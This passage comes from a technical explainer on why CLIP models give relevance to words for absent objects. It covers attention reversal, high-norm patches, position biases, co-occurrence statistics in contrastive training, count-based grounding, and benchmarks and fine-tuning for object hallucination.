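$$\text{softmax}(QK^\top)\,V \quad\text{became}\quad \text{softmax}(VV^\top)\,V$$

The formulas leave out a scaling factor. With the change, each patch draws mainly on patches with similar content. Making this change only in the last layer, without retraining, raised the object-minus-background score on PASCAL Context from −16.7 to 29.1. That is strong evidence that the encoder has the information to locate objects and that its last attention layer misplaces it. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, which swapped in an image encoder with much better attention maps and found the reversal unchanged. Subtracting shared features added only about 3 points to the full method, so the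 shared text component isn't the main cause of the reversal.

Two 2026 papers on making larger models faster report the same effect. Models that answer questions about pictures often process hundreds of patches per image, and token pruning saves time by discarding most of them. In *CLIP Tricks You*, Lee and Choi (2026) studied which patches to keep when the task is to outline an object that a phrase describes. They used RefCOCO, a collection of such phrases, and ranked each image's 576 patches by similarity to the text. Patches that lay mostly on the described object clustered near the bottom of the ranking. The pattern also appeared in two related models, MetaCLIP and SigLIP.

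They then kept only some of the patches and measured how well the predicted outline overlapped the true one. Averaged over four budgets, the overlap score was 52.7 for the most similar patches, 65.0 for random patches, and 66.1 for the least similar. High-similarity patches are clearly a bad choice, but low-similarity patches are barely better than random ones, so low similarity alone is weak evidence that a patch shows the object.

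Lee and Choi attribute the reversal to CLIP's training, which aligns only the class token with the text's end marker. Object patches get a weaker training signal from these two tokens and keep more local detail, which makes them less like the text vector. They support this explanation with rankings and an approximate derivation, but don't retrain CLIP to test it.

The pruning method in *AnchorPrune* (Oh and Kim, 2026) first keeps a core of image patches chosen by their similarity to the question, then adds others for context. When the method kept 32 of 576 patches, choosing the core by low similarity instead of high raised accuracy on POPE, a test of object hallucination, from 74.2 to 85.3. The score on MME, a broad test of perception, rose from 1245.4 to 1394.7. The score on TextVQA, which involves reading text in images, hardly changed (53.7 to 54.2). Oh and Kim state that they are not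 claiming that CLIP's similarities are always reversed, or that the negated similarity measures relevance.

That caution applies to flipped heatmaps. Because the rescaling stretches every map to run from 0 to 1, a flipped map for "tree" will have a bright region even in a photo without trees. In the 2023 comparison, flipping the map raised its overlap with the labelled object from 17.4% to 37.4% on the PASCAL VOC photo collection, while CLIP Surgery reached 55.8%.

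### The text attention sink

Lee and Choi also found that CLIP's end marker, which becomes the text vector, pays little attention to the words describing the object. In the last layer, those words received 0.14 of its attention, while the start marker received 0.68 and instruction words such as "please segment" received 0.15. They call this a text attention sink and suggest that it leaves the text vector with little meaning, which would strengthen the reversal.

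The sink may also help explain the shared text component. The start marker has no earlier tokens to draw on, so its vector is the same for every caption. When the end marker puts most of its attention there, every caption's embedding includes some of the same content. The amount depends on the attention weight and on the size of what the start marker passes on, which Lee and Choi didn't measure.

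### High-norm patches

Some vision transformers, including versions of CLIP, produce a few patch vectors that are much longer than the rest. These high-norm patches tend to appear in uniform areas, such as a clear sky, where a patch adds little information beyond its neighbours. The network seems to reuse them to store information about the whole image, so they no longer describe their own part of it.

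Suppose one of the 14 sky patches in the horse photo is a high-norm patch. For the word "sky", the other 13 have a similarity of 0.12, the patches outside the sky have 0.10, and the high-norm patch has 0.22 because the picture as a whole matches "sky" well. After rescaling from 0 to 1, the high-norm patch is 1, the ordinary sky patches are about 0.17 and everything else is 0, so the heatmap shows one bright dot in an almost blank sky. A test that checks only the brightest patch would count the word as correctly located, although that patch's score may come from the horse and the field.

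Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so in this map the patch stands out only because of its direction. In methods that use unnormalised vectors, the extra length can make its value even larger. A simple check is to make the same map for "horse" and for the empty text. If the patch is bright in all of them, its brightness isn't specific to "sky". The spots that Li and colleagues saw in the empty-text map may have the same origin, but they attributed the spots to features shared across categories and didn't measure vector lengths. CHILI, a method for explaining images through concepts, filters out patches with long vectors.

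### Position in the caption

A word's position in a caption affects how much it contributes to the score. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) took the first two sentences of captions from DOCCI, a set of photos with long descriptions, and put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. The copies add no information but move the description later in the caption. Retrieval became less accurate for OpenAI's CLIP, for a version trained on public data, and especially for Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2. Swapping the two sentences also reduced accuracy for all four models, with SigLIP2 dropping the most, by 8.5%.

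Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on longer captions, still has this problem. Its retrieval fell by 9.7% when Lavoie and colleagues swapped the opening summary with the fourth sentence. It fell by 17.1% when they deleted the summary, but deletion also removes information, so only the swap measures the effect of order.

First sentences usually carry the most information, so it is hard to tell whether a model favors early positions or important content. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, separated the two by cutting each caption into six segments, keeping one, and moving it through all six positions, with padding in the others. Every segment worked best at the start. Long-CLIP found the right photo 58.1% of the time with the first segment at the start and 27.8% with it at the end. When they trained the model on captions with shuffled sentences,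 accuracy still fell from 58.1% to 38.2%. Sentence order in the training captions therefore seems to explain about a third of the drop.

Ordinary CLIP showed a weaker preference for early positions on short COCO captions. The effect on the twelve-word horse caption may be small, because that test spread its positions over the whole 77-token window and "sky" is still near the start of it. Position should matter more in a long description that ends with the weather and the background, where "sky" could get little relevance despite being clearly visible. The low value would correctly describe what CLIP computed but would be misleading about the photo. Rewriting the caption as "under a blue sky, a horse in a field near a tree" keeps all the words, so comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how much word order matters.

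### Position in the image

Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, found that CLIP often misses objects away from the centre of an image. They used What'sUp, a set of photos in which an object is on, under or beside a piece of furniture, and counted "on" as central and the other positions as off-centre. The model had to choose among four descriptions: the object, the furniture, both, or a distractor. The correct answer was always both. All 17 models did worse on off-centre objects, by between 17.5 and 56.0 percentage points:

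| Model | Central | Off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the smaller OpenCLIP model systematically preferred a wrong answer when the object was off-centre. These photos differ in more than position. A dog under a table may be partly hidden, and CLIP may associate some objects with being on tables. Chew and colleagues therefore pasted small pictures of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds, either in the central cell of a grid or in its outer ring. The gap remained, which is better evidence that position itself matters.

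They traced the loss to the class token. In one photo, its attention concentrated on a table in the centre, while other patches still attended to a bottle and a socket nearer the edge. They also used SpLiCE to break the image vectors of two other photos into concepts. "Dog" had a weight of 0.034 when the dog was in the centre and dropped out of the top concepts when it was at the edge. Drawing a red circle around the dog brought the word back with a weight of only 0.005.

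If the same loss affects scenery, it lowers the scores of visible scenery, while the shared text component inflates the scores of visible and absent things alike. In the invented example, "sky" has a CLIP score of 0.21, of which only 0.03 is specific to the word. If the sky's position at the edge of the frame cut that 0.03 to 0.01, "sky" would score 0.19, the same as the absent tree.

It is uncertain whether the sky is disadvantaged in this way, because Wu and Albreiki got a different result for images. They cut each image into seven segments, kept one, moved it through all seven positions and filled the rest with a uniform colour. For five of the seven segments, Long-CLIP retrieved the right caption most often when the segment was at the start or end of the image rather than in the middle. Ordinary CLIP showed a similar pattern on COCO. When every segment stayed in place, the middle one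 was the most useful, but that reflects what photographers put there.

In What'sUp, the off-centre object competes with furniture in the middle of the picture, whereas Wu and Albreiki left nothing else in view. That could explain part of the disagreement, but the pasted pictures had no competing object either and still did worse near the edge. Also, one of the two experiments used small single objects and the other used slices of whole scenes. A sky is closer to a slice of a scene, and CLIP reads patches row by row from the top, so the sky's position might even be an advantage.

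## How training ties words to their usual surroundings

The field can contribute even to the part of a score that is specific to "tree", because CLIP learns the word from every training photo whose caption contains it, and many of those photos also contain grass, sky and fences. Each photo comes with only a caption, so the training data doesn't list the things in the photo or mark where they are.

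### What the training loss rewards

Training uses batches of $N$ photos and their $N$ captions. CLIP scores every photo against every caption, which gives $N$ correct pairings and $N^2 - N$ incorrect ones. Training then adjusts both encoders to lower a number called the contrastive loss. If $s_{ij}$ is the CLIP score of photo $i$ and caption $j$, the loss, as Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues give it in *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024), is

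$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to a photo's own caption among all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability that it gives to a caption's own photo among all the photos. The multiplier $\tau$ enlarges the small differences between cosines. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, and its value reached about 80 in one model that Schrodi and colleagues trained.

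*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) restates a standard result about this loss. For a photo $x$ and a text $y$, the ideal value of $\tau s$ is

$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The numerator is how often the photo and the text occur together, and the denominator is how often they would by chance. Suppose a photo comes with $N$ captions, one that belongs to it and the rest drawn at random. The probability that a given caption is the right one is proportional to $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$, which equals the same ratio. CLIP's fractions match these probabilities when $\tau s$ equals the log of the ratio plus a constant.

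The result assumes that the scoring function can take any form. It also assumes, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) states, that the incorrect pairings are independent random draws from the same data.

A real CLIP model can only approximate the log ratio because it computes its score by multiplying two vectors of limited length. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of multimodal learning, cites a proof that vectors of $d$ numbers can't exactly reproduce a table of log ratios if the table's rank exceeds $d + 1$. The rank is roughly the number of independent patterns in the table. For ViT-B/32 the limit is 513, which is very low for a table covering hundreds of millions of photos and captions. CLIP's scores also have a lowest possible value, so they can't match the log ratio of a pair that never occurs, which is minus infinity.

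*A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) argues that representations can be useful without capturing the log ratio, and notes that some methods with no obvious connection to it outperform contrastive ones. This argument is about usefulness, and it comes from work on altered copies of images, not on captions. The paper accepts the formula but lets the constant differ from photo to photo, which would affect comparisons between photos but not the ranking of captions for a single photo. The log ratio is therefore a guide to what training pushes CLIP towards, but doesn't predict any particular score.

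### A worked count for "tree"

Suppose "tree" occurs in 2% of all captions but in 6% of captions for photos of horses in fields. If we treat "the caption mentions a tree" as the text, the ratio is 0.06/0.02 = 3. Showing a horse in a field is therefore enough to raise a photo's ideal score for "tree" by log 3, or about 1.10. With $\tau$ at 80, that is about 0.014 on the CLIP score's scale.

The 6% is an average over photos with and without trees. Suppose there are 10,000 photos of horses in fields and half of them show a tree:

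| Photos of horses in fields | Number | Captions with "tree" | Share | Ideal score for "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree in view | 5,000 | 580 | 11.6% | log 5.8 ≈ 1.76 |
| No tree in view | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% | log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 |
| Both groups | 10,000 | 600 | 6.0% | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |

An image encoder that recorded every visible detail would give "tree" a score of −1.61 on the treeless photos. One that recorded the horse and the field but not whether there was a tree would have to give all 10,000 photos the same score, and the best single value is 1.10. The loss doesn't reward matching "tree" with a treeless field. The absent tree gets a positive score when the image vector doesn't separate the two groups of photos, so the score depends on how strongly training pushes the encoder to separate them.

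### Why random captions seldom correct the association

CLIP learns which captions don't fit an image from the incorrect pairings in each training batch. To learn that a treeless field doesn't go with "tree", it needs batches that pair a photo of a treeless field with a caption that would fit if it didn't mention a tree, but randomly drawn batches rarely contain such a pairing.

Suppose the 10,000 photos belong to a collection of 10 million, so that one caption in a thousand is about a horse in a field. Schrodi and colleagues used batches of 1,760 pairs in one experiment. In a batch of that size, each horse photo is compared with 1,759 captions besides its own. On average, fewer than two of these describe horses in fields, and about 0.1 also mention a tree, so the useful comparison occurs in roughly one batch in ten. The other captions are about things like kitchens, cars and birthday parties,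 and the model can tell the photo's own caption from those by the word "horse" alone. A batch twenty times as large would contain about two captions that mention both a horse in a field and a tree, among some 35,000 others.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, random captions would still lead to the ideal score. In practice, distinguishing a field with a tree from one without has little effect on the loss, and many easier distinctions affect it more. Captions also provide little evidence that something is absent. Hardly anyone writes that a photo has no tree, and in the table 4,420 of the 5,000 photos with a tree have captions that don't mention it, so most captions read alike whether or not the photo has a tree.

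Moeller and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss may give CLIP too little supervision to tell apart objects that often appear together. This could explain their results, but they don't test it by retraining. They propose adding training examples aimed at such pairs, much as some developers train CLIP on deliberately wrong captions.

### Visible things that captions leave out

Captions also leave out most of what a photo shows, which Schrodi and colleagues call information imbalance. The image encoder doesn't receive the caption, so its output can't depend on which visible things the caption mentions. Training therefore favors an encoder that gives most of the vector to things captions usually mention and represents the rest more weakly or in fewer dimensions.

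They argue that this produces object bias, a tendency for objects to affect CLIP's vectors more than attributes such as colour or size do. To measure it in images, they take the average similarity between photos that show the same object and subtract the average between photos that show different objects. They then compute the same difference for attributes, subtract it from the object difference, and halve the result, so a positive value means a bias towards objects. Most of the 98 CLIP-like models they examined had positive values, though models trained on more data tended to have smaller ones.

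Schrodi and colleagues found that the attribute words they counted in LAION-2B captions appeared more often than the object words, so the advantage objects have over attributes doesn't seem to come from object words being more common. They proposed that it depends on how likely a caption is to mention an object or attribute when the photo shows it.

To test this, they built a synthetic dataset of handwritten digits that vary in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour, with captions such as "5-large-yellow". They trained five small CLIP models, each on captions that always mentioned one factor and mentioned the others at random. The constant factor was different for each model, and each model was biased towards the factor its captions always mentioned.

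A further test separated this effect from that of overall word frequency. When every word was equally common across the dataset but only the digit was in every caption, the bias towards digits was between 0.34 and 0.41, depending on the length of the vectors. When every caption mentioned all the factors, the bias fell to between 0.14 and 0.22. Whether captions mention a factor therefore explains much of the bias but not all of it. The rest may be related to the number of possible values, which is ten for the digit and between two and seven for each attribute.

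Schrodi and colleagues also trained three models on CC12M, a collection of captioned web photos, using full captions, half of each caption, or a quarter of it. Fuller captions gave better retrieval and a smaller gap between the regions that image and text vectors occupy. Schrodi and colleagues did not report object bias for these models, so the evidence that fuller captions reduce it comes from the digits.

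The experiments compare objects with attributes, and "sky" is neither a typical object nor an attribute. But the digit models became biased towards whichever factor their captions always mentioned, so the same should hold for scenery. If people seldom mention the sky when they caption a photo of a horse, training does little to make the image encoder represent it strongly, and "sky" should score low even when the sky is clearly visible.

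The log ratio can be negative even for something visible in the photo. Suppose 4% of all captions mention the sky, because people photograph sunsets, but only 2% of captions for horses in fields do. The ideal score for "sky" on a horse photo is then log 0.5, or about −0.69, however blue the sky is. An encoder that fails to detect that the photo has no trees would give "tree" 1.10. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could make "sky" positive, since indoor photos lower its overall rate. Either way, the score reflects how often people mention a thing in captions for such photos, which can differ greatly from how often it is visible. The negative values that CLIP4DM gave to visible scenery are consistent with this, although nobody has traced them to caption statistics.

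Omissions from captions also make the false match with "tree" more likely. If captions rarely mention the trees in photos of horses, recording whether a tree is present does little to reduce the encoder's training loss, and photos with and without trees end up with similar vectors.

### Placing a word by counting

*CAPTOR* (Yoshai and Shaked, 2026) provides strong evidence that a system trained on co-occurrence can learn objects as well as the scenes they appear in. Its method learns where to place words by counting, with no text encoder and no gradient training on captions.

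CAPTOR starts with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text. DINOv2 turns each of 15,000 captioned COCO photos into a 14-by-14 grid of patch vectors. A clustering program sorts the patches from all the photos into 640 groups, called visual words, so that patches with similar content share a visual word. Each photo is then described by 640 numbers, which give the fraction of its patches that belong to each visual word. If a visual word contains 14 of a photo's 196 patches, all showing a cat's fur, its number for that photo is about 0.07.

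The method next compares photos whose captions mention a term with photos whose captions don't. For term $t$ and visual word $k$, the signature is

$$s_t[k] = \frac{\text{mean share of } k \text{ with } t \text{ in the caption} - \text{mean share of } k \text{ without}}{\text{standard deviation of } k\text{'s share}}$$

For "cat", the visual word with the highest value had a mean share of 0.071 in photos whose captions mention a cat and 0.00006 in the others.

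A rare term can show a large difference by chance because it appears with only a few photos. Yoshai and Shaked correct for this by shuffling the captions. For "handbag", which appears in 34 captions, they pick 34 photos at random, recompute the signature and record its largest absolute value. They do this 200 times and take the 95th percentile as the term's null. Dividing the real signature by the null shows how far it exceeds chance. "Handbag" had a raw maximum of 3.57 and a null of 1.85, while "person" had 0.631 and 0.060. The raw value for "handbag" is more than five times larger, but it is only 1.9 times its null, compared with 10.5 times for "person".

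In the simplest version, a patch gets the label of the term with the highest corrected value for its visual word. In one comparison, dividing by the null raised the mean intersection over union (mIoU) for labelling COCO photos from 0.429 to 0.511. mIoU is the area where the prediction and the true label agree divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. The final version combines several sets of visual words, makes the terms in a caption compete for patches, and averages scores over patches that look alike.

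That version scored 0.565 mIoU on COCO. ProxyCLIP, which uses CLIP's text encoder and a second image encoder that groups similar patches, scored 0.502 with the same averaging (95% interval for the difference, 0.044 to 0.081). Talk2DINO, which trains a link between CLIP's text encoder and DINOv2, scored 0.566, about the same as CAPTOR. Comparing CLIP's patch vectors directly with its text vectors scored only 0.190.

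The comparison shows that co-occurrence over many photos can be enough to place a word on its own object. Cats appear on sofas, on beds, in gardens and in people's arms. The surroundings change from photo to photo while the cat patches recur, so the counts for "cat" concentrate on cats. The result depends on how much an object's surroundings vary across the training photos. By this reasoning, CLIP should learn "tree" well if its photos include many trees without fields and many fields without trees. The comparison doesn't show that counting is better than CLIP's training, because CAPTOR uses a different image encoder and its developers chose several settings with labelled photos.

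The COCO test also leaves out the hardest cases. It scores only grid cells where one labelled object covers more than half the area, about a third of all cells, and every cell must be assigned an object name. A method can therefore do well on the test and still find objects where there are none.

### Things that usually appear together

CAPTOR does worse when objects rarely appear apart. On COCO, it labelled 55% of microwave cells "oven", 54% of potted-plant cells "vase" and 60% of cup cells "dining table". Training associates every term in a caption with the whole photo, so when a caption mentions a cup, the table in the photo also becomes associated with the word "cup".

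Yoshai and Shaked tried to fix this by estimating all the terms together. In their example, a visual word for table surfaces fills 30% of every photo whose caption mentions a dining table and 2% of every other photo. Three-quarters of the captions that mention a bottle also mention a table. Counting each word separately therefore links "bottle" to table surfaces, because they fill an average of 23% of each photo whose caption mentions a bottle. In a joint estimate, mentioning a table adds 28 percentage points and mentioning a bottle adds nothing.

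In one test on COCO, the joint estimate raised the share of microwave cells labelled correctly from 25% to 34% and cut the share mislabelled "oven" from 64% to 54%. The estimate slightly lowered the average over all classes, so the final COCO version doesn't use it. On Pascal VOC, where many errors were bottles and plants labelled "dining table", it raised mIoU by 0.022.

The joint estimate can separate two things only if captions mention both. If captions mention "skis" but not "snow", the estimate has no other term for the snow patches and leaves them assigned to "skis". CAPTOR made this kind of error when Yoshai and Shaked scored whole photos, including the background, labelling snow as "skis" and water as "surfboard". In the first 500 photos, it gave object names to 13.2% of background pixels more than 56 pixels from any object, compared with 2.0% for Talk2DINO. When both CAPTOR and ProxyCLIP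 averaged over similar patches, CAPTOR's overall score of 0.350 was level with ProxyCLIP's 0.353, so the advantage it had on object cells disappeared.

Counting alone produces these words for absent objects. The shuffled-caption null doesn't prevent them, because it only tests whether a term occurs with some visual pattern more than expected by chance. "Skis" can pass because it occurs with snow. All 78 COCO terms passed, including "microwave" and "cup".

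Scenery words are especially likely to be tied to their usual surroundings, since captions rarely name surfaces and backgrounds. An older method that counted co-occurrences also had trouble with them. In *Unsupervised Textual Grounding*, Yeh, Do and Schwing (2018) linked a word to an image concept when the concept occurred more often with the word than it did overall. With one object detector, the method found the right region for 68.9% of animal phrases but only 24.9% of scene phrases. Selecting the whole image was right for 45.8% of the scene phrases. The detector was built for objects, so counting may not be the main cause of the poor result on scenes.

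The wording of captions can also cause a method to mislabel things it has separated visually. On lung tissue, one version of CAPTOR labelled 48% of tumour-associated stroma (the supporting tissue around a tumour) as "tumor". Its visual words separated the two tissues well, but pathologists often call the whole area a tumour in their captions. For similar reasons, CLIP might learn "tree" as a word for wooded countryside even if its image encoder could tell a tree from a hedge.

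### Whether CLIP attaches words to particular objects

CLIP could detect everything in a photo and still fail to match each description to the right object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tests this with images such as an orange square beside a blue triangle, where CLIP has to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. CLIP can't reliably pick the correct one because it treats both captions much like the same unordered set of concepts.

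According to the paper, CLIP shows this bag-of-words behaviour only when it compares an image with a text, not within images or text alone. The vectors therefore seem to record which colour belongs to which object, but this information has little effect on the cosine between them. This result alone doesn't explain why CLIP gives relevance to words for absent objects, because a bag of concepts could still be accurate, containing "tree" only when a tree is visible.

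Yamada, Tang and colleagues (*When are Lemons Purple?*, 2022) found a more specific error, which they call Concept Association Bias. Given a picture of a lemon and an eggplant, CLIP scored "purple" above "yellow" as the lemon's colour. The researchers then made 494 pictures, each showing two different fruits or vegetables on a white background, and had CLIP choose the colour of one of them from five options. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. CLIP chose the correct colour in 1.1% of cases and the other object's colour in 93.2%. With a single object it was right 92.9% of the time, so it could recognise the colours.

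Their explanation is that "lemon" already covers the yellow in the picture, because the word and the colour are so closely associated. Adding "yellow" therefore contributes little, while "purple" helps to cover the eggplant, which the text doesn't mention. If so, the bias should disappear when the colours are unnatural, such as a red lemon beside a green eggplant. With such pictures, CLIP chose the correct colour in 43.6% of cases and the other object's colour in 51.7%, which is close to an even split. This is good evidence that learned associations cause the error, though the unnatural pictures came from an image generator and were harder for CLIP even when they showed only one object.

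The same pattern appeared for parts of objects, such as a plant's leaves or a car's wheels. It was also similar across nine versions of CLIP with image encoders of different sizes. OFA, a model trained only to generate its output one token at a time, named the correct colour 85.5% of the time and the other object's colour 7.8% of the time. But OFA also differs from CLIP in design and training data, so the comparison can't show that the contrastive loss alone is responsible.

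A stronger association can easily look like better grounding. In one attempted fix, Yamada and colleagues added a network on top of CLIP that processes the image and text vectors together, and trained it to answer questions about photos. Accuracy rose from 1.1% to 35.2% for objects in natural colours but fell from 43.6% to 21.6% for objects in unnatural colours, where the model usually chose a colour that wasn't in the picture. They suggest that the extra training mainly taught the model which colours objects usually have.

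If "purple" can partly cover an unmentioned eggplant, "tree" may partly cover an unmentioned field. A simplified example shows what would follow. Suppose the vectors had just three entries, for horse, field and tree, and the photo of a horse in a treeless field was (1, 1, 0). The word "tree" adds 0.3 to the tree entry and, because trees and fields so often appear together, another 0.3 to the field entry:

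| Caption | Text vector | Cosine with the photo |
|---|---|---|
| "a horse" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 |
| "a horse near a tree" | (1, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.85 |
| "a horse in a field" | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| "a horse in a field near a tree" | (1, 1.3, 0.3) | 0.98 |

Mentioning the absent tree raises the score by 0.14 when the caption doesn't mention the field and lowers it by 0.02 when it does. This is only a prediction about CLIP, because real CLIP vectors have no separate entry for each thing and Yamada and colleagues didn't test scenery. Anyone with a photo of a treeless field can check the prediction by scoring the same four captions.

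## How often CLIP prefers captions that name absent objects

Naming an absent tree can raise or lower a caption's score, depending on the photo and on what else the caption mentions. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark, OHD-Caps, that measures how often CLIP prefers an incorrect caption. Each image comes with one correct caption and 27 altered ones. CLIP scores all 28 and passes only if the correct caption gets the highest score. Random guessing would pass 3.6% of the time.

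### One correct caption among 28

To make the altered captions, the researchers use a segmentation program to list the objects in the image, then pick nine objects that aren't on the list. Three are random, three are among the most common in the dataset ("popular"), and three are the ones that most often appear with the objects in the image ("adversarial"). For the horse photo, a random object might be a toaster and an adversarial one a fence.

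GPT-4 inserts one, two or all three objects from a group into the caption, which gives 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 captions per group and 21 in total. For the other six captions, it removes one or two visible objects. If the caption doesn't mention an object to be removed, GPT-4 changes some other detail instead.

The test set has 500 images each from COCO, Flickr30K (another collection of captioned photos) and the part of NoCaps with objects that COCO doesn't cover. These are some of the 2024 results, as the percentage of images passed:

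| Model | COCO | Flickr30K | NoCaps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 22.4 | 22.6 | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| NegCLIP | 32.8 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| SigLIP B/16 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 23.8 | 30.1 |
| CECLIP | 52.8 | 40.8 | 23.4 | 39.0 |
| SigLIP SoViT-400m | 50.8 | 41.4 | 26.6 | 39.6 |
| BLIP2 | 62.6 | 42.2 | 41.2 | 48.7 |

NegCLIP and CECLIP are versions of CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on COCO with deliberately wrong captions. CECLIP gained 37.6 percentage points over the original on COCO but only 13.2 on NoCaps, so much of what it learned seems specific to COCO. BLIP2, unlike CLIP, has a component that processes the image and the caption together, but it still failed on about half the images.

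Liu and colleagues' published scores combine the results for random, popular and adversarial objects with those for removals, so they can't show whether co-occurrence is to blame. If captions with "fence" added beat the correct caption for the horse photo more often than captions with "toaster" added, that would suggest CLIP was responding to the field.

### What the all-or-nothing score hides

CLIP fails an image if it prefers even one of the 27 altered captions to the correct one, so a score of 14.3% doesn't necessarily mean that it nearly always prefers false captions. If exactly one altered caption beat the correct one on each failed image, CLIP would have ranked the correct caption above 96.8% of the altered captions overall. If all 27 beat it each time, that figure would be 14.3%. The published score is compatible with any figure in this range.

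If the 27 comparisons were independent and equally hard, winning 93% of them would give a score of about 14%. They aren't independent, though, because each inserted object appears in four of its group's seven captions. One word that CLIP strongly associates with the scene can therefore change the results of several comparisons on the same image.

SugarCrepe gives a more direct estimate because it compares the correct caption with one altered caption at a time. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that CLIP ViT-B/32 preferred the correct caption 90.9% of the time when the other caption replaced an object, and 77.2% when it added one. CLIP therefore preferred the caption with the added object nearly a quarter of the time. If it had a 77.2% chance of choosing correctly in each of 27 independent comparisons, it would pass only about 0.1% of the images in OHD-Caps. Its actual pass rate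 is higher, so either the alterations in OHD-Caps are easier on average, or CLIP's errors cluster on certain images.

### Caption length and wording

The altered COCO captions in the test set have an average length of 16.3, presumably in words. Liu and colleagues don't give the average for the correct captions, but captions in FOIL, which also come from COCO, average 10.7 words, so most altered captions are probably longer than the correct ones. If CLIP tends to score longer captions higher whether or not they are right, caption length causes some of its failures.

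Long captions can also make a false word matter less. *Long-CLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP's retrieval accuracy improved only slowly once captions passed 20 tokens, and puts the model's effective limit at 20 tokens or fewer. The altered Flickr30K captions average 21.1 tokens, so a false object near the end of one may hardly change its score, leaving CLIP to choose among captions with nearly equal scores.

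Some of the altered captions aren't clearly false. One of the paper's examples shows a barber trimming a man's neckline at the side of a street. The altered caption adds "sky" by placing the man "under the sky", which is true of anyone outdoors even if the photo shows no sky. Another example removes "person" from a caption about a snowboarder, leaving "A snowboard glides down the mountain slope", which is incomplete but not really wrong. Adding one object can also remove another. When GPT-4 added an absent car to the original snowboarder caption, it dropped the visible snowboard.

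A fairer test would also include captions that use about as many extra words to describe something visible. If CLIP preferred those captions just as often, it would be favoring longer captions in general.

### Adding one wrong thing to a short phrase

Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, ran a test with this kind of control. They took a short correct phrase from a caption and added one wrong detail. For a photo of elephants near a log, "log" became "log and zebras". A language model proposed the wrong details, and the researchers checked every one in the test set against its image. This check matters because a proposed detail can happen to be true. Another model judged that this was the case in about a quarter of the unchecked training examples, though that model was unreliable.

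Adding a wrong detail to a short, correct phrase raised its CLIP ViT-B/32 score more often than it lowered it. The short phrase scored higher than the longer one in 40.2% of 254 comparisons, compared with 50% for random guessing. The added detail was a wrong object in 195 comparisons and a wrong attribute, such as colour, in the rest. The short phrase scored higher in 34.5% of comparisons when a different language model wrote the additions, and in 46.6% on photos from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images.

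To control for length, Kargi and colleagues also scored a correct addition, such as "log and elephants". CLIP should score the correct addition highest, the short phrase second and the wrong addition lowest. It produced this order in 26.0% of the 254 cases, compared with 16.7% expected from random ordering. CLIP responds to what the added words mean, but weakly. The test doesn't measure how often CLIP prefers "log and elephants" to "log and zebras", which is an easier choice.

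CLIP preferred the caption with an added absent object much more often here than in SugarCrepe, where it chose the correct caption 77.2% of the time. One likely reason is that SugarCrepe starts with a full caption, while this test starts with a fragment. "Log" doesn't mention the elephants, and "zebras" may partly describe them. This fits the simplified example in the previous section, where "tree" raised the score of "a horse" but lowered the score of "a horse in a field". The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the two benchmarks also use different wrong objects.

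### Fine-tuning on altered captions

Liu and colleagues argue that CLIP fails because the wrong captions in its training batches are too easy to reject. They therefore fine-tuned it on 16,000 images from COCO and Flickr30K, each with 27 altered captions. For an image vector $v$, let $t^+$ be the correct caption's vector, $t^-$ the vector of a caption from another image, and $t^{neg}$ the vector of an altered caption. The image-to-text half of the ordinary contrastive loss becomes

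$$\mathcal{L}_{i2t} = -\log\frac{e^{\tau\, v\cdot t^+}}{\sum_{t\,\in\,\{t^+,\,t^-,\,t^{neg}\}} e^{\tau\, v\cdot t}}$$

The only change is that the altered captions now count in the denominator, so a high score for one of them increases the loss. Two more terms set minimum gaps, $m_1$ and $m_2$, between scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \max(0,\; m_1 - v\cdot t^+ + v\cdot t^*) \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \max(0,\; m_2 - v\cdot t^{neg} + v\cdot t^-)$$

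Here $t^*$ is any incorrect caption, altered or not. The first term pushes the correct caption's score above those of all the incorrect ones. The second pushes altered captions above unrelated ones, because an altered caption is still partly right. The researchers gave each term a weight of 0.1 and set both gaps to 2. If the products are cosines, 2 is the largest difference possible, so these terms would keep pushing the scores apart throughout training.

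Fine-tuning raised the OHD-Caps score from 14.3% to 82.5% for ViT-B/32 and from 23.3% to 88.8% for the version of ViT-L/14 that takes 336-pixel images. Nearly all of the gain came from adding altered captions to the ordinary loss, which brought ViT-B/32 to 80.1% without the extra loss terms. Average accuracy on several image classification tests barely changed, but accuracy on ImageNet, a large test of object categories, fell from 63.3% to 60.5% for ViT-B/32 and from 76.6% to 72.8% for ViT-L/14.

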